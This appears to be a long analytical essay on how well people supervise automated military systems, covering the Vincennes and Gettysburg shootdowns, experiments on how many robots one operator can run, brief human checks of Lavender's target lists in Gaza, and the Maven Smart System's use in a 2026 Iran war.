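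The verdict that Aegis had worked as designed is accurate for the radar and the computer, but it hardly covers the interface, which left the most useful number off the screen the captain was watching. Crist was right that the air-warfare officer should have looked down, but a good display would have made that unnecessary.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

Fogarty had recommended research on how stress affects crews in highly automated warships. The Navy then set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which studied training and displays together. One of its laboratories had six workstations that imitated those in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. Researchers gave teams simulated air-defence problems, recorded their errors and worked out what a better display should do.

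*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype that came out of this work. The researchers first tested experienced officers in busy coastal scenarios, set during peacekeeping operations, and found that existing systems served the officers poorly. These officers were in a laboratory and not under fire, which makes it harder to explain the failures on Vincennes entirely by panic or by one crew's weaknesses.

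The researchers based the prototype on two ways experts reason. In recognition-primed decisions, an expert sees that a situation resembles a familiar one and knows from experience what to do. In explanation-based reasoning, which people use when the evidence conflicts, they build a story that accounts for as much of it as possible. With earlier displays, officers had to combine the raw data in their heads. The prototype's six modules combined the data for them, to improve their awareness of the situation and reduce their mental work.

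On Vincennes, the familiar pattern was an attack by an F-14. A display that supported recognition might have shown the aircraft's climb as a line, which is much harder than a number to confuse with range. A display that supported explanation might have shown the evidence for a fighter beside the steady climb, civilian code and position inside an air corridor that suggested an airliner.

Such a display is only as reliable as its sources. It would have omitted the false Mode II code if it had taken IFF replies from the main computer, but it would have presented the identification supervisor's mistake as evidence if it had accepted what he typed in.

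The baseline tests used the old displays, so they support the diagnosis but don't show how much the new displays reduced errors. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans for the programme's last phase, which was to develop guidelines for combining displays with practice. This seems sensible, since the air-warfare officer on Vincennes had a display that showed the right answer but believed what his colleagues said instead.

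### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Gettysburg had one of the Navy's most modern versions of Aegis, with far better sensors and networking than Vincennes had in 1988, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Its crew still mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing at American ships.

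The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's displays showed the two jets as "unknown", although The Washington Times (2025) reported that "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly.

Several systems that might have corrected the picture were working badly:

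- **IFF.** The equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment. Sometimes it showed out-of-date replies, and sometimes it did not match replies with the shared radar picture.
- **Link 16.** This is the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. It had been down for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shooting, but its performance had been poor for weeks.
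- **Radar.** The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg's watchstanders did not know the IFF system was not working. The lack of a friendly reply therefore looked like evidence of a threat, as it had to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A clear warning that the IFF system had failed might have helped, but because the interface problem was different from the one on Vincennes, a larger altitude display would not have helped much.

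Soon after the Gettysburg incident, a naval analyst, Wills, compared it with Vincennes and told the American Homefront Project (2025) that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". That fits Gettysburg better than Vincennes, where the text displays showed the correct altitude. Telling crews to distrust their screens would therefore have been bad advice in 1988.

Public accounts do not establish exactly how long the crew had to assess each jet. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. TWZ reported that a Navy officer believed key crew members had failed to take steps that would have prevented the firing. If they had time for those steps, time pressure alone did not cause the firing, although the threat of a real cruise missile must have made waiting feel dangerous.

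The warnings came too late for the first jet, but the third was still in danger. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that the supposed missile now had the symbol of a friendly aircraft. Yet the officer supervising the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported, citing the investigation.

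### What the crew did not know about the plan

Much of the missing information was about the plan, which radar could not show. Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the whole strike group but took no part in planning that night's attack on Yemen. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to raise concerns.

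U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. Business Insider reported that investigators also thought fatigue might have contributed.

On Vincennes, one officer did speak up, shouting "possible COMAIR", but the crew was also fighting a gun battle and hearing repeated reports of an F-14. The captains of both ships depended on a team to assemble the picture, and because the members of each team shared the same wrong expectation, having more people at the screens gave little protection.

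The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported. Rogers's decision would look much worse by that standard, because several consoles showed the correct altitude.

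The newer standard gives captains a stronger reason to question what they are told. It can also be unfair, because information may be somewhere on the ship without reaching the captain. The investigators partly recognised this, finding that the Gettysburg captain had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the decisions constraining him were beyond his control. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

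The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. Other crews in the Red Sea may therefore have been trusting equipment with the same fault.

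## Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise

On a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser, several people supervise one weapon system. Armed forces would like one person to run many drones, missiles or ground robots. Researchers have tried to find out how many one person can manage, using formulas, simulators and, in one American programme, real robots in a mock town.

### The fan-out formula

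Fan-out is roboticists' term for the number of robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance to that level.

Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of that time. One robot uses a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's attention. The operator has no time left when the shares of all the robots add up to one, so the fan-out is the inverse of a single share:

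FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10, one person can run seven robots. While the first robot works alone, the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other six, finishing just as the first needs attention again. This is the same limit as for target reviewers, applied to a team of one, and it leaves as little spare time.

The formula treats both times as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich explain why they vary. During an interaction the operator has to choose a robot, work out what has happened to it, plan what it should do next and turn the plan into commands. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding each robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If each interaction in the example took 15 seconds instead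 of 10, the fan-out would fall from seven to five.

An interface can speed up the choice by directing the operator to whichever robot seems to need help most. This works badly if the software misjudges which robots need help. For example, a robot with a broken wheel makes no progress, so the software might keep sending the operator back to it when it is best abandoned.

Neglect time also depends on the operator's trust. An operator who distrusts a robot will check it sooner than necessary, and one who trusts it too much may leave it stuck. Operators have to guess how long each robot can manage alone, which helps explain why the usual models overestimate how many robots one person can run.

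A team with a higher fan-out does not always get more done. Designers can increase a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, because it then takes longer to run into an obstacle.

### Drones that wait for attention

The formula leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They add this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

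FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 10 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to four.

The formula is rough because when one drone waits while the operator handles another, the same seconds count as waiting time for the first and interaction time for the second. Cummings and Mitchell do not offer the result as an exact prediction.

They measured waiting in a simulator, where twelve people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Nine of the twelve were active-duty officers or in officer training. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change their plans when threats or targets changed. Groups of three used different decision aids:

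- a table of targets and times;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Waits caused by an operator failing to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not working on anything else. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. Most of the waiting therefore came from poor awareness rather than a shortage of time, and a clearer display might improve awareness.

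When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting, the predicted capacity fell by 36% for the group that only had to veto arming and firing, and by up to 67% for groups with other decision aids. The group that received suggestions struggled to control its four drones because its members kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each group had three people, so the comparison between decision aids is weak. The finding that unnoticed problems accounted for a large share of the waiting is more convincing, because the share was similar in every group.

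Better alerts can recover some of the lost awareness. In another experiment, software tracked operators' eye movements, predicted when they would fail to protect a drone from a hazard, and warned them. The warnings halved the rate of damage.

### Retargeting Tomahawk missiles in flight

Unlike earlier Tomahawk cruise missiles, the Tactical Tomahawk can accept a new target in flight, so someone has to watch the missiles and decide which to redirect. Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on this job in a simulator, giving them 8, 12 or 16 missiles to supervise.

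The operators had two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table showing which missiles could still switch to which targets, and a chat box where superiors sent instructions and questions.

With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three performance measures and had lower situation awareness. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline when the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

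The experiments also supported a limit on how busy operators should be, because performance fell significantly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This threshold could help designers predict overload before a system enters service. In the example without waiting, five robots would keep the operator busy 71% of the time, so the limit would allow four robots instead of seven.

Chat messages, as well as the number of missiles, made supervision difficult. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), the experimenters repeatedly told operators that retargeting came first and that answering questions in the chat box was their least important task. But many operators answered all their messages first, even when a missile urgently needed a new target.

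Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to retarget. Chatty people scored lower overall, with a moderate correlation of about −0.29. Cummings had not planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive. But it shows a weakness in the fan-out formula, which includes the time an operator spends on robots but not the time spent on colleagues.

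Software that coordinates the weapons can help people handle more of them. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared manual control with software coordination for groups of 4, 8 and 16 flying munitions. The hit rate did not depend on the number of munitions or on whether software coordinated them, but people found targets less efficiently without the software.

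The number of machines one person can supervise varies by system. In practice, the ratio has ranged from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

### A swarm of about 100 robots

In November 2021 researchers tested much larger groups of robots at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. The test was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots from a room with no view of them. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

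The commander assigned tasks rather than steering the robots. Adams told Oregon State University that the job was like a quarterback's, choosing a play and making small adjustments. For example, a commander could point at a building and order a survey of it. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route.

Several other features kept the workload down. The team prepared mission plans in advance, and the commander launched them in stages. The display grouped robots working on the same task and hid less relevant discoveries. Sounds announced important events, and a synthetic voice reported failed tasks.

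To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these measurements into estimates of mental, physical, speech and hearing load. Every five seconds an algorithm combined the estimates into a score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts with two commanders, 377 of 12,181 scores (3.1%) reached that threshold.

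Some periods were worse than that average. On 16 November the team launched as many robots at once as it could to impress visitors. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the commander's scores were in the overload range, compared with 5% during the rest of the shift. This result fits other researchers' proposal that operators cope better when a swarm grows gradually, although the commander also found the visitors stressful.

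The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, longer than the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. It happened the next day, when the communications network kept failing while the commander was trying to direct 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift the commander directed more than 100, mostly without overload, so faults in the system were evidently more demanding than the number of vehicles.

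On another occasion the position data fell at least half a minute behind. "We were flying blind," one commander said. This commander knew that the display was out of date, whereas the crew of USS Gettysburg did not know that their identification system had failed.

The finding that one person can supervise 100 robots needs qualification. After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some simulated, but they were not all active at once. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which tasks to order. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so ordinary soldiers might do worse.

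The workload scores are also uncertain. The headset could not track eye movements, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual load with an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. A constant average would miss peaks in visual load, which they expected to be a major part of the job. However, stress raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical load look too high, so the true rate of overload could be above or below 3.1%. The scores also measure only how hard the commanders were working, not how often they missed something important.

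### Decisions to use force

Letting the software choose the robots kept one OFFSET commander's workload manageable. In some shifts, however, the software could not be relied on to keep real and simulated drones apart. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones individually and felt "red lined".

Decisions to use force are often like this. Before an attack, someone has to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That takes facts about the particular target, such as what a building is for and who is inside, and making a drone better at flying itself does not make those facts quicker to check.

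Suppose a drone can work alone for an hour and then needs ten seconds of attention. The fan-out formula gives 361 as the number of drones one person can run. If each drone finds one possible target an hour and each target takes six minutes to check, that person can check only ten of the 361 targets found each hour. Improving the drones' autonomy would raise the fan-out, but the person could still properly check only ten targets an hour.

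A commander can also direct many robots with one order. On 16 November, one OFFSET order was meant to assign nearly sixty vehicles. But one approval can properly cover sixty targets only if the same relevant facts hold for all of them. That is sometimes a reasonable assumption, such as when a salvo of missiles is heading for a ship on the open sea, but it fails if one of the supposed missiles is a returning fighter jet.

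Mistakes also differ in how easily the operator can correct them. Nobody can reverse a mistaken strike, but a neglected robot often just stops or goes the wrong way, and the operator can deal with it a minute later. The fan-out formula accepts some loss of performance for that reason, as long as performance stays above a threshold.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well people judge targets. In the four-drone simulation, the software could fire if the drone was armed, at the assigned target and within its time window. None of these conditions concerned civilians. The operator was responsible for deciding whether firing was appropriate, but the published measurements concern delays.

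In the OFFSET exercises, printed tags represented enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots identified each one by looking up its tag number. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects could make more errors and so increase the commander's workload. The programme had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the robots were often out of contact. A commander who had to confirm real targets would probably want live video, and the workload scores do not include the time needed to watch it.

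Lawyers and commanders can sensibly approve the targets before launch and leave the operator to manage the weapons if the facts will not change before impact. The Tomahawk operators worked in roughly this way, following preset rules and orders from superiors. But operators retarget a missile in flight because the situation has changed. If civilians may have moved into the new target area since it was approved, somebody has to check again before the missile arrives, and the operators with 16 missiles were already struggling without that task.

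## Brief human checks of machine-generated target lists in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. In the bombing of Gaza that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software that found targets far faster than analysts could by hand. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender picks out people. Both are decision-support systems that do not fire weapons, so the dispute over them centres on how carefully people checked their output.

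Most of what the public knows comes from two investigations that rely on anonymous insiders. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Dwoskin (2024) drew on accounts from more than a dozen people and some documents for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald republished. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two reporters spoke to some of the same people.

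### From a score to a strike

Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the "target bank", a list of targets ready for attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in late 2023, reported that Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, but during the 2021 war the new system produced 100 a day.

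According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for them in the rest of the population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

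One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The source thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned to treat those workers' communication patterns as suspicious.

Abraham's sources described these steps for a suspected junior militant in the early weeks of the war:

1. Lavender gave the person a score above the threshold.
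2. An officer checked that the person was male.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the suspect entered his family's home.
4. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a preset limit, which one source put at 15 and another at 20.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs because they were cheaper.

### Twenty seconds for each name

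The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. The officer spent that long on each target and did "dozens of them every day". "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, apart from giving a stamp of approval. Other sources agreed that the only human check required before an attack on a junior suspect's home was of the suspect's sex.

The sources said that the army had allowed this about two weeks into the war, after staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The time it saved is easy to work out:

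37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 person-hours

37,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,170 person-hours

Ten minutes is only an illustration, and nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 an officer checked. But 6,170 hours of checking was possible. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Divided equally among them, the work comes to about 21 hours each, or less than two twelve-hour shifts. It would have taken longer in practice, because they had other work, including Gospel's recommendations, and not all of them were analysts.

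B.'s 90 checks, at 20 seconds each, take half an hour. An eight-hour day has room for 48 ten-minute checks, so unless other duties filled the rest of the day, B. had time to check many of the names more carefully.

The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. But B. said the army lowered its threshold for attack on days when it had too few targets, and people with lower scores were presumably less likely to be militants. The definition of a correct result is unclear too. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government and police, but elsewhere describes the other 10% as people outside its military wing. Under the looser definition, a police officer could count as a correct result.

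### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejected this account in a published reply to the Guardian, which had also reported the officers' claims. It does not mention Lavender by name, and calls the system in question "simply a database". The two sides disagree on four points:

| Question | Officers' accounts | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | It scores people on how likely they are to be militants | It cross-references intelligence sources |
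| Status of the names | Officers could treat them almost as orders to attack | They are not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Human check | For junior suspects, at times only their sex | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each junior suspect | An individual assessment for each target |

The IDF's denial on the first point is hard to believe. The IDF replied that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in 2023 the colonel who headed the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, and added that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture, so the evidence does not depend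 on the anonymous officers. The footage does not show how carefully analysts checked the results after October 2023.

The IDF's reply about the human check mostly describes what its directives require. A unit under pressure can skip the independent examination they require, so much of the reply could be true even if B. is right. However, the IDF also told +972 that "each target is examined individually", which contradicts the officers.

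Dwoskin's sources suggest that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One person accepted that change as normal in wartime, but complained that soldiers then "sometimes cut all the work". Another said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

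Citing Dwoskin's article, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) judge in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The three-minute minimum in Dwoskin's article supports their judgment about the early reports, but the article also describes checks only of whether the target was male, so it is weak evidence that very brief checks did not happen.

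Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. Some said the general approval of Lavender's lists came roughly two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If both accounts are right, far fewer than 37,000 people may have been bombing targets after a 20-second check.

Later publications have repeated the claims more than they have tested them. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a June 2025 report by a United Nations special rapporteur, which states that the Israeli military developed Lavender and Gospel to generate lists of targets. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) study six government AI systems, including Lavender, and find that human oversight fails when users do not carry it out. They relied on public sources, which they acknowledge have gaps. An Associated Press investigation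 carried by Fortune (2025) reported that Israel also used commercial American AI models to sift intelligence.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. The most useful records would be logs of when an analyst opened each name, whether they looked at the evidence behind it, and what they decided. After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, similar recordings showed investigators where the crew's memories were wrong.

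The rejection rate would be especially useful evidence. If one name in ten was wrong, analysts who examined each name properly should have rejected about one in ten. A rate near zero would strongly support B.'s account. Investigators would still have to compare a sample of strikes with independent evidence about who the targets were, because even analysts who took their time could have been wrong.

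### What the check could detect

Officers could check a suspect's sex by listening to his voice. The army assumed that the militant groups' armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had made a mistake. The check would catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using, but not one that he had given to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

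Suppose 10 names in every 100 are wrong. Even if half of those ten were women, checking for a male voice would remove five people and leave five wrongly identified men among the remaining 95. Listening for longer would not help, because male civilians and male militants both sound male.

To catch those five, a reviewer would need to know why the score was high and who currently had the phone. Dwoskin reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. Ten minutes with that information might have revealed a shared name or an old phone number, but not necessarily who was carrying the phone that day.

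Senior commanders were worse off because their reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Without that label, they could not know which recommendations deserved more suspicion. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the source. This was a clear interface failure, and it would have been easy to fix if the army kept track of where each finding came from.

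One soldier's unit used another display to estimate how many civilians remained in an area of northern Gaza where the army planned to bomb about 50 buildings. The software divided the number of phones connected to a nearby mast by the estimated population of the district. If the result was 25% or less, a traffic light turned green and the case could go to a commander.

In a district of 1,000 people, half might be children without phones. If 240 adults and 240 children are still there, the software counts 240 phones and displays 24%, which is green, although 48% of the residents remain. The figure also covers the whole district, so the software would show green even if one building were crowded and the rest of the district were empty. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

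A better display could have shown a range instead of a colour, and warned that the count left out children and switched-off phones. This would have made a difference only if commanders were willing to hold back when the count was uncertain.

### Pressure for more targets

B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without asking anyone senior, because the number of attacks had fallen. A source who worked in the army's target division described following a checklist with no time to study a target in depth. The source felt that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

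According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Israel set up a targeting directorate in 2019 because in earlier conflicts its air force had run out of known targets within weeks. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021.

Under this pressure, an interface that halved the review time would probably have led to twice as many targets rather than better checks. Interface design also has limits. Analysts could open the evidence with a double-click, but Abraham's sources said that officers did not have to look at it.

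Commanders had also decided beforehand most of what a reviewer might have questioned. They had set the threshold for counting someone as a militant and the limit on civilian deaths, and the target's rank usually determined which bomb was used. If the officers' accounts are right, the reviewer had little left to decide except whether the voice was male.

Some officers defended the arrangement. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in war, and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, which is a serious reason to use a score but not a good reason to skip the check, because officers cannot tell from a 90% success rate which ten people in a hundred are the mistakes.

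It also does not meet the IDF's own standard, which requires an independent examination of each target. In its statement *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch argues that no attack should rest solely on a machine-learning recommendation. It adds that Israel would be violating the laws of war if its forces harmed civilians by acting on these tools without sufficient scrutiny. This conclusion depends on the disputed facts.

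Other writers disagree about where the fault lies. The German site netzpolitik.org introduced *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, by stating that an analysis shows that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine in April 2024 instead stressed how people chose to use the software. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions".

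These explanations are compatible. In earlier wars an officer had to build a case against each person by hand, which kept the list to a few dozen senior militants. The software removed that limit, and according to the officers, commanders chose not to replace it.

The Israeli military could have capped the number of targets at what its analysts could check. Checking 430 targets a day for ten minutes each would have taken about 72 person-hours, or nine analysts working eight-hour shifts. Even at five hours per target, the longest vetting time that Dwoskin reports, the work would have taken about 270 analysts. That would have been a large commitment of staff, but fewer people than the target centre already employed.

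## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 Iran war

About 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre. A US Army corps has tried to do similar work with about 20, using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the American company Palantir. US forces used Maven in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, missiles also hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people.

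The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. The name now covers both the algorithms that find objects in images and the program in which staff view the results and plan strikes.

### From satellite image to weapon

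Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop. A strike goes through these steps:

1. Maven gathers images and other data from satellites and other sensors.
2. Computer-vision algorithms highlight objects that might be targets.
3. An intelligence analyst reviews the highlighted images and passes on possible targets.
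4. Decision-makers choose among them, and the request goes to the chain of command for approval.
5. Staff match each target with a weapon and a firing unit, which receives the data digitally.
6. Analysts examine images of the damage and store their assessments in the same system.

Maven's users see a map of targets and friendly forces, and can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways to hit them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Albergotti compares this to ordering a takeaway from an app that recommends dishes. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, scans and summarises documents for the planners.

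Without Maven, Army staff do most of this work by hand and cannot easily get satellite images. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error, so using a single program can prevent mistakes as well as save time.

Maven adapts the screen to each user's role and security clearance. This lets allies share the system, but the commander who approves a strike may therefore see less than the analyst who proposed it. Probasco left out the technical details because the military still uses the system. Public accounts don't make clear how prominently Maven shows the age of its information.

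Maven's algorithms have been much less reliable than people at recognising objects. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, but operators still need to know that the objects it highlights deserve less trust in those conditions.

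Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, and the developers improved it. The soldiers had direct access to those developers, which a unit in combat may lack.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the corps's development exercises. These exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

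The corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many regard the earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history.

This is an impressive gain, and much of it probably came from gathering and forwarding data, which software does well. But the comparison concerns efficiency and does not establish that 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000, and misidentifying a practice target harms nobody. Many of the interviewees had helped to develop the system, which gave them a reason to think well of it. The comparison also leaves out the staff of at least 21 software companies whose work the 20 relied on.

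Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If the cell of 20 had to make them all, each person would have

20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

Checking each target for six minutes would take 100 people. Many firing units could make decisions in parallel, so the 72 seconds is not a forecast. However, the goal sets a number of decisions but no minimum time for each, so a unit that was falling behind could meet it by checking less.

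Saving time elsewhere in the process carries no such risk. A general from the corps said in 2024 that soldiers could now send a target digitally in under a minute, C4ISRNET reported. That figure doesn't include the time needed to check the target. If a target may soon move, sending the data faster leaves more time to check it.

General Michael Kurilla started the effort as the corps's commander and judged the developers by how efficient targeting became. He later led US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, and introduced elements of Maven there. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

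### One target every 86 seconds

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, gives a total of more than 1,000 targets after 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The White House counted more than 13,000 over a slightly longer period, the first 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. On the first day the average interval was

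86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

for the whole force. Over the 38 days the average was about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes.

These intervals do not show how long the review took, because many people can check targets in parallel and can begin before the war starts. Albergotti's sources said that a fixed site like the military compound in Minab would normally come from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers. Reviewers would then have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

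If reviewers had spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets, about 21 people on duty at any time could have finished in the 48 hours available. If they had spent 20 seconds on each, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender's list, one person could have finished in under six hours. In either case, the force could have struck one target every 86 seconds.

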